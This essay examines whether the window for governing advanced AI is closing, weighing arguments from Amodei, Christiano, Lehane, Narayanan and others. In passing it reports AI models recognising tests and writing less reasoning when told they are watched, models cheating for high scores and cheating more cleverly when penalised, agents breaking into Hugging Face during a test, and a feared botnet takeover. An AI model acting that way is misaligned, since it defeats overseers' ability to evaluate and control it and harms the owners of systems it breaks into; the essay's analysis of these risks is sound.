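# Is the window for shaping advanced AI closing? The argument from development timing

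## What it means to say the window is closing

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), "the window is closing" means that people can still make advanced AI safe, or bring it under public control, but only for a limited period that is coming to an end. Many people in AI research and policy hold some version of this view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, warns that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments may be losing the ability to restrain AI development. These worries are different, because a state could miss its chance to write good AI laws and still be able to shut down a data centre, or write good laws and be unable to shut one down.

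A window of opportunity is the period in which a given actor can still achieve a given aim without unacceptable sacrifice. A claim that one is closing should therefore specify who is supposed to act, on what, to what end, and which event will end the chance. "Humanity must act on AI before it is too late" is too vague on all four points for anyone to check. A more specific claim is that the American and Chinese governments can limit how much computation goes into training an AI model for as long as most of the necessary chips sit in a few large data centres. This may be wrong, but someone could check it by counting the chips in those data centres.

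The last blank, the point of no return, is the hardest to fill. This is the moment after which an action that used to work no longer does, and Barnett concedes that nobody can currently locate one. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it. Barnett concludes that governments should move early. That may be right, but the same ignorance makes the claim hard to test, since a government might not notice that it had just passed the point. Often there is no single moment anyway, and acting gets harder until no government would be willing to do it.

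### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, developers first gather and clean a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the first large phase of training, the model learns from that text to predict what comes next. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of calculations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They then train the model further, in a phase called post-training, to shape how it behaves, for instance which requests it refuses. Then the company deploys the model, monitors it, issues updates and starts on a successor. In practice these steps overlap, according to the *International AI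 Safety Report 2026*, a multi-country expert assessment, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

A choice can become fixed at any of these steps, though not equally firmly. If users find bad behaviour after deployment, the company can often post-train the model again without repeating the expensive first phase. But if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the company cannot retrain other people's copies. Keeping the weights private is of limited help because, as Barnett points out, ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and no one knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. Running the finished model takes only a few specialised processors, whereas training it may take 10,000 or 100,000.

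Developers can make different choices with each new model. That would change with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. A flaw in one generation might then pass to the next with nobody well placed to catch it.

### Four windows

People who warn about timing usually have one of four windows in mind, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

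| Window | Who acts | On what | To what end | What ends the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | AI developers | Training methods and system designs | Systems that behave safely | A flawed design has too much built on top of it, or a dangerous model exists in copies that nobody can recall |
| Legislation | Lawmakers | Bills and the votes for them | Binding rules | Public attention and political will move elsewhere |
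| Physical restraint | Governments, above all those of the US and China | AI chips, data centres, chip factories | The ability to slow or stop training | Too many chips are untracked, or dangerous models become cheap to train |
| Weapons rules | States and their negotiators | Autonomous weapons | Limits that armies observe | Armies depend on the weapons too much to give them up |

Unlike the other windows, the window for legislation reopens. A policy window, an idea that the political scientist John Kingdon developed in 1984, is a short period in which public attention, a workable proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings review of the research, describes how a crisis or a persistent advocate can open one. The effect of a crisis depends partly on whether the public already cares and whether organised groups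 are ready to use it. The proposal must then survive vetoes and party bargaining, which stop many ideas that had reached the agenda. Waiting for accidents is a poor way to make law, but a bill that fails this year may still pass after the next one, so its failure is not in itself a point of no return.

The option of physical restraint is much harder to recover once lost. Barnett has in mind an international regime in which governments ban training above a set amount of compute, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory and restrict research that would make the ban easy to evade. This looks feasible today largely because a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option away and grades each by how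 far anyone could reverse it. Four count as reversible, including company lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, and five almost impossible, including steady progress in training efficiency and the mere creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The gradings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but the distinction is sound, since a government that later agreed to inspections still could not make engineers forget more efficient training methods.

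An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States' chance to limit such weapons depends on what their rivals have already fielded. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, observes that in Ukraine cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the battlefield faster than any treaty could regulate. The example shows how quickly military practice can move ahead of negotiation, but it does not show that the chance to limit autonomous weapons has gone, because AI-assisted targeting may leave the decision to fire with a person.

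Any of these windows can close while the others stay open. If talks on weapons collapsed for good, chip factories would be no harder to monitor. If AI chips spread too widely to track, a legislature could still make companies liable for harm or require them to publish test results, and Barnett accepts that such rules do not require comprehensive monitoring of training. A burst of political will would not give engineers a way to build a safe system. But the windows are connected. A ban on large training runs needs political backing, so a government that has registered every chip may still fail to act.

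The report by Bommasani and colleagues shows how easily two kinds of window can be confused. Its main example is the internet, whose early designers wrote its protocols for a small, trusted community. Commercial networks then grew on top of those protocols, and the security flaws stayed. The report concludes that California has a window for AI policy, but the internet's engineers had a window for design, while California's lawmakers have one for legislation. The report relies on a connection between the two, since early rules can push developers to build safety in. Whether that works for AI depends on how much of an early design survives into later models, and we can't determine that from the internet's history.

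### The Collingridge dilemma

Most talk of a closing window draws, knowingly or not, on David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, a society must know about them while it can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about the harm to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

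*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in 1908. Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows what worried some legislators that July. One member asked the government to refuse registration to cars capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning from the public highway any car that could exceed fifteen on the level, because fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the road surface. The industry was young enough that such a rule would have been practicable. But the complaint was not about air pollution or lead in petrol, the harms Collingridge had in mind. By the time it was, towns and whole industries had been built around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

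The dilemma supports waiting as much as early action. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring how ready countries are for the possibility of conscious AI, uses it to argue that the time to build institutions is now. That conclusion relies only on the half about losing control. Someone who took the other half as seriously would reply that rules written in ignorance may fix the wrong problem, as a fifteen-mile limit aimed at dust would have done. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, covers both halves, noting that early action is easy but uncertain, while delay brings clarity but makes action harder. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, calls the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Measures that come too early may prove useless or unnecessary, while a sudden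 leap in capability could make later ones impossible.

Collingridge's advice for dealing with this difficulty was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could have early on. Croy's answer is that foresight comes in degrees. People could predict little about the car in 1908 but a good deal about the electric car in 1990. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these cases it resembles, and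 so how far its effects can be predicted.

The record since 1980 is better than the bleakest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well, especially where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes. They have had more trouble with diffuse, expanding and loosely defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI well. The article counts rules that lag behind a technology and then catch up as a success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime.

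### The argument as a set of premises

With these pieces in place, the argument from timing can take a definite form.

1. AI development has gone far and is moving fast.
2. Choices that people make early are hard to undo later.
3. People are already making harmful choices, since they are programming machines to kill.
4. We know enough now to choose well.

Therefore, we should act now.

The deadline follows from premises 1 and 2 together. Speed alone would not create one, because if every choice were easy to reverse, fast progress would only mean frequent corrections. Much of the evidence on speed concerns a model's time horizon and its doubling time. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and the doubling time is how long that length takes to double. Premise 2 is about path dependence, in which earlier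 choices change which later choices are possible or easy. Its strong form asserts lock-in, which is path dependence so strong that a choice stays in place even when a better one is known. The weaker form is easier to defend but gives a softer deadline, because a choice that is difficult but possible to reverse leaves some room for changing course.

Premise 3 counters the view that leaving matters alone is the safe default. If people are already making bad choices, doing nothing means accepting them. The premise sets no deadline, because autonomous weapons would be just as troubling if AI research stopped tomorrow. It bears directly on only one of the four windows. The people who build and buy weapons are mostly not the people who train frontier models, and a link from one group's choices to the other's would need its own evidence. Premise 3 is also in tension with premise 2. If harmful choices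 have already been made and early choices are hard to undo, then the chance to prevent those particular choices has partly gone, and the advice to act now starts to sound late.

Speakers usually leave out premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it, since acting quickly does not help people who do not know what to do. The Collingridge passage that supports premise 2, about control becoming costly and slow, also contradicts premise 4 for any technology that is still young. Anyone who quotes it to show that time is short needs a further reason to think that AI is an exception, or that we now know enough to control AI and still can.

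The more careful writers rely on a more modest version of premise 4. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated and opening talks between the US and China so that a later government could decide with better information whether to halt AI, but does not claim to know whether it should. Bommasani and colleagues likewise favour rules that would generate evidence, such as disclosure requirements and the reporting of harmful incidents, and say they are uncertain whether the most alarming forecasts are right. Keeping a choice open takes less knowledge than making it, but it still takes some, as Croy's objection to Collingridge implies. For example, Barnett proposes limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards renting computing power instead. A government that adopted this proposal would have to judge whether the danger justified the burden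 on those buyers.

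## The case that the window is closing

The people who wanted to slow AI down used to be mostly sceptics, academics and opponents of new data centres. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, founders and chief scientists of leading AI companies increasingly supported a slowdown too. In late July more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help create a way of slowing development. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each published an essay calling for urgent action. In November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto on the risk that AI systems take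 over. These people disagree about what to do, but they make mostly the same argument.

### From automated research to lost control

The argument starts with AI systems doing part of the work of building AI. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that AI agents can perform some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and writes that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Lehane denies that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is happening today. They differ mostly in how they define the term, since Amodei means AI's growing ability to help build the next generation, while Lehane means AI systems driving one generation after another on their own.

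The second step is that progress speeds up. Amodei believes this has been happening since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's own contribution. Christiano's main example is mathematics. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a report on his second lecture, he argues that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, though it also attracts more money and attention. The comparison is only suggestive, because someone can check a proof by reading it, whereas a new training method usually needs an experiment on expensive chips. Christiano also cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which he reads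 as consistent with a rough doubling of the pace over six to twelve months.

Meanwhile, oversight is falling behind AI development. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It argues that AI-accelerated research could make a set of rules obsolete within months. It cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which together give a 12- to 15-fold annual gain. CFG calls this a gain in "effective capability", which is misleading, because a model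 trained with twelve times the effective compute is not twelve times as capable. But CFG's argument that rules take years to pass and could become obsolete within months doesn't depend on that figure.

Faster legislatures would solve only part of this problem, because developers may lose track of what they are building. Christiano predicted in October, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to check other AI. The existing checks are already weakening. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which could recognise about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less down.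 Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can tell the test from real use.

The last step is that correction becomes impossible, which could happen in two different ways. One is that the AI systems themselves prevent it. In the lectures, Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He and Amodei both point to the incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worries that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

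In the other case, people could still switch a system off, but doing so would put them at too great a disadvantage, because a rival has stolen a copy and will keep using it. This could happen without a takeover, as it requires only weak security at the companies and a rival willing to use the stolen system.

### Whose window, and what ends it

Lehane writes that lawmakers have a "closing window to establish durable safeguards" before capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. The policy window in his title can reopen after the next incident, but if capabilities have already outpaced institutions, the new burst of attention may come too late to help. Lehane also borrows the idea of a "defenders window" from his colleague Greg Brockman, meaning a period in which the best AI can help defenders repair critical systems before powerful hacking tools spread. That window would close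 when those tools become widespread, whatever Congress does.

The employees who signed the letter want an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development before anyone needs them. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day of its release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,224 a day later, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories address the government because each company faces what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. All of the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows alone falls behind the rest.

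Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reported that in November he said Christiano's lectures put the possibility at 18 months, which he called terrifying. That Friday he was scheduled to brief the 27 EU leaders in Dublin, at their first summit devoted to AI. Most of them had come to discuss catching up with the US and China, and the other invited speaker, the head of the French AI company Mistral, was to speak about competitiveness. Hinton's change of mind suggests that Christiano is persuasive, but it isn't a second forecast, because the 18-month figure comes from Christiano.

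Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he argues that they should do so now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The title implies that a ban would be too late once someone has built superintelligence.

| Speaker | Whose chance, and to do what | What ends it | Stated date |
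|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Governments, to build tools for slowing AI | Automated research outruns understanding and control | None |
| Lehane | Lawmakers, to set lasting safeguards | Capabilities outpace institutions | None for the closing; wants Congress to act before it adjourns |
| Amodei | Companies and governments, to let safety work catch up | Misaligned AI becomes able to do catastrophic damage | 6–12 months from September 2026 for an internet-wide botnet |
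| Christiano | Developers and governments, to slow down while they still can | AI that people cannot control | High risk within three years of November 2026, meaningful risk within 6–12 months |
| Hinton, in Freedom Bunker | Governments, to respond | AI becomes smarter than people | Possibly 18 months, following Christiano |
| Miotti | Governments, to prohibit superintelligence | Someone builds it (implied) | None |
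| CFG | Governments, to lay down basic rules and standards | AI advances and spreads faster than they can adapt | None |

The dates refer to different events, so they do not show a consensus that disaster is a year away. Hinton's 18 months refers to AI becoming smarter than people, which would not by itself end human control. Amodei's six to twelve months refers to what a misaligned swarm could do, and he does not say that one will do it. Four of the seven give no date for the window closing.

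### Why slow down before the danger arrives

Christiano's most distinctive argument is that companies can't rely on continuing until models become dangerous and stopping then. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him giving two reasons. The companies' methods for assessing risk may be too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. And even if a company did notice and held a dangerous model back, someone might steal the model, or the techniques for building it, and continue with less care. The company would then have to choose between resuming development and letting the thief win the race.

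Christiano has some evidence that theft is easy. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If amateurs could do that, a state's intelligence service presumably could too. Christiano thinks fixing security would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. He thinks the risk may become serious in about the same time, so a company that waits for clear signs of danger before starting repairs would probably finish too late.

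Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and resume once their security is good enough. Thieves could steal any improvement made before then. The proposal is narrower than a halt to AI, and people could keep using existing models. It depends on companies using the pause to fix their security. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

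Amodei has a different reason for slowing down now, because he thinks researchers could make good use of more time. He did not want a pause when people proposed one in 2023 because, he says, nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour researchers need to understand. He believes that if developers spent even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels, they could greatly reduce the risk.

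This is the best answer any of them gives to the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei claims that people now know enough about AI to work on the problem and can still change the outcome. But next year's models will presumably be even more informative, so the same reasoning could support waiting again. He rules out waiting because of the danger he sees in the next six to twelve months, so his case for slowing now depends on that forecast as well as on how much there is to learn.

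The economics blog Noahpinion divides the argument of the employees' letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, for example because a slowdown would delay the cures for disease that Amodei himself expects from AI. Christiano and Amodei both explain what the extra time would be for, which most people calling for urgency don't do, but neither shows that the time they ask for would be enough.

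### Slow down, prohibit, regulate or keep building

Lehane wants Congress to pass safety requirements, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. Until it does, OpenAI will support state laws, and he endorses four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back. He accepts that development may have to slow or stop and wants shared standards for deciding when. In the meantime, OpenAI would keep building, using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. He insists that the rules should not become a policy on open-weight models, even though he expects these models to approach the capability of today's best models and become widely available. Once that happens, rules for a handful of laboratories would do little about open-weight models.

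Amodei wants to slow progress without stopping it. His September plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he adds that companies should set standards together while they wait for laws, which take time to pass. By November he wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it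 safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

That belief is the main difference between Amodei and those who want a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. Under the prohibition, developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, whereas Amodei would let them keep building at a controlled speed while they find out.

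Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so would not affect the process that worries Amodei, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still help build its successor. The Hugging Face attack also came from agents in a company's own test.

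CFG's researchers are the most worried about acting badly in a hurry. They call the AI Act an important step but warn that it may be premature and may commit institutions to a path that does not fit how AI develops. They advise putting more technical experts into government, making laws easier to revise and improving forecasting. They also suspect that serious international cooperation may become possible only after an incident bad enough to force leaders to act. If that is right, the best political opportunity may come after the first great harm, which complicates the argument that the window is closing.

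Any international slowdown would also need the support of governments that have so far shown little interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### Who gains from the urgency

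Several of these people have money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* discusses the warnings alongside Anthropic's draft filing with US regulators and the $20 billion that xAI had raised. A company that warns its product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, so the letter was not simply a staff revolt.

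Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. The usual charge of capture, that big companies want rules too expensive for small rivals to follow, doesn't fit Lehane's proposal well, since he would exempt start-ups and small developers. It is harder to dismiss the charge that the leading companies would benefit from all having to observe the same speed limit, because none would need to fear that another would pull ahead. Amodei presents something close to this as an advantage, saying that coordination would provide more time without developers losing their commercial position.

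The signatories' conduct does not settle whether they mean their warnings. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, which was expensive. But Rodriguez also reports that testers told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that it released the model anyway. A cynic would conclude that the warnings are insincere. The signatories could answer that the release illustrates their point that no company can realistically slow down alone.

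Hinton, CFG and Miotti have no frontier model to sell, although a campaign group also benefits when people feel that time is short. Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee, yet he tells laboratories to stop some of their most valuable work. He speaks only for himself. He is also modest about his own alternative, putting the chance that his non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, will succeed at closer to 10 percent than 50.

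It makes sense to discount the companies' claims most where outsiders cannot check them, such as claims about how much AI speeds up their own research. Outsiders can confirm that the AI Act took more than three years without trusting Anthropic. The companies' interests are also relevant to which remedies they favor. Lehane and Amodei both prefer remedies that let their companies continue, as those interests would predict.

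### Numbers without a model

Christiano's estimates are the most quoted part of the case, and it is easy to quote them without their conditions. His coin-flip estimate assumes that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and it has no date. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect developers to act that way, but he still considers it exceptionally high under realistic policies. For the coming year, he told his interviewer, the risk is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if companies go full speed ahead without precautions. Constantin's headline gives this as "about 10%", although Christiano was describing an order of magnitude. He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, but a takeover would require more than that capability.

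He told his audience in Toronto that no quantitative model produces these figures and that there is no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to take a rate. Any number is therefore "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, similarly called a 10 percent estimate from Hinton "not grounded on science". This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is close to zero, since they have no model or reference class either.

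Christiano's forecasting record is of limited help. He says his most obvious mistake has been expecting progress to be slower than it was. That is a reason to take short timelines more seriously, but it is little evidence of whether fast progress leads to a takeover. No takeover has ever happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one. An uneventful 2027 would not refute him either, because a 10 percent risk usually does not come about.

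How much this matters depends on the remedy. Putting evaluators inside companies, or fixing security that amateurs can breach, would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1 percent, partly because both would also help against ordinary misuse and theft. Stopping work on algorithms for six to twelve months has greater downsides and needs a higher risk estimate to justify it. Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe could mean giving up its benefits for decades. A subjective estimate with no model behind it is a weak basis for such a ban, unless one also thinks developers should have to prove safety first.

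## The case that there is still time, or that the chance will return

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the fullest statement of the view that there is more time than Amodei and Christiano suppose. Some critics who care less about speed think that writing rules now would do more harm than waiting, and others think that lawmakers who miss a chance to pass a law usually get another.

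### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products. Invention can be very fast while adoption hardly moves. Their main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rearrange the whole factory around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that this last stage had not really started for AI even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

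More capable AI would not remove most of these delays, because they come from outside the technology. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down. New drugs and economic policies need trials on people, and societies probably won't let the number of trials grow as fast as computing power.

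On this view, failures should also be small and happen early. Before an organisation trusts a system with important decisions, it will try the system on minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and so ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

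This argument doesn't require AI research to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it strange that interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that year. One disappointing model is indeed little evidence of how fast organisations change. Impressive figures don't settle the matter either. When Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 of how much of its research its models were doing, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is a long way from automating a process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He recalls that a year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

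This is a good argument about jobs and economic growth, but it is weaker on safety, because slow adoption only protects people from harms that depend on adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson made this objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepting the thesis on economics but not on risk. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on governments making society more resilient. But defences have to spread through the same institutions, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly those change, the defences will arrive slowly too. A criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears, while a hospital has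 to find the money and staff to repair its systems.

The 2025 essay also treats AI's risks as coming mainly from deployment, so the speed of research hardly matters. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Early failures are also reassuring only if developers can see them, which is less certain now that models such as Astra can often detect when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers have the advantage of being able to look inside the model. That may be so, but engineering problems take time to solve, and the amount of time left is still in dispute.

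Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. That possibility doesn't worry him much, because he expects the remaining bottlenecks to lie outside the laboratory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is less relaxed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because AI has improved so fast in fields where answers can be checked, and partly because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

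The study is hard for outsiders to check. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns well-specified tasks, and Narayanan argues that the work left for humans is whatever people can't specify. The study therefore weakens the claim that AI research is slow more than it weakens the claim that society will be slow to use the results.

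On fully automated AI research, Narayanan is closer to the people calling for urgency than his reputation suggests. He thinks human bottlenecks are essential for staying in control, and that a closed loop without people could break that control. He would rather regulation target that loop than training compute or superintelligence.

### Whether language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts the technology itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. His argument assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover. An answer of n tokens then has a probability of (1 − e)^n of still being correct. With an error rate of 1 percent, this is about 37 percent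 after 100 tokens and practically zero after 1,000. These assumptions are poor, because models can notice a mistake and go back, and current ones finish programming tasks that run to many thousands of tokens.

LeCun's argument about data is better. Text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking at things and handling them, and he has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from all its text. He wants systems that learn from video how the world behaves and plan by predicting what their actions would do. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build them, so he has a commercial interest too.

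Yann LeCun's predictions about what models can't learn from text have not all held up. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data well but do not reliably learn abstract rules that apply to unfamiliar ones. He thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary programming. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In 2025 he argued that he had been right to call for this combination, because newer models write and run computer code while answering. If he is right, developers have already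 begun to overcome the obstacle that was supposed to slow them down.

If human-level AI needs a different design, the window for making that design safe has hardly opened, because nobody has the design yet and safety research on today's models may not carry over to it. LeCun drew roughly this conclusion in 2023, when he told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. But a system can do serious damage without being generally intelligent. Marcus also expected human-level AI to take a long time, yet he thought the models of 2023 were dangerous, partly because they were unreliable, and in May of that year he told a US Senate committee that there should be an agency to oversee AI.

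### Rules written in ignorance

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would object to early rules even if AI were advancing as fast as Amodei believes. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise. He opposes what he calls the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to prove safety first. Thierer thinks this requirement does great damage by preventing new products, and that nobody notices this loss the way they notice an accident caused by a new product.

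His favourite example is the internet in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration and Congress chose to let companies experiment and kept regulation light. For AI, he proposed in 2024 that Congress declare a "learning period" that would bar states from passing many new AI rules. He took the idea from a 2004 law that delayed federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft while the industry gained experience.

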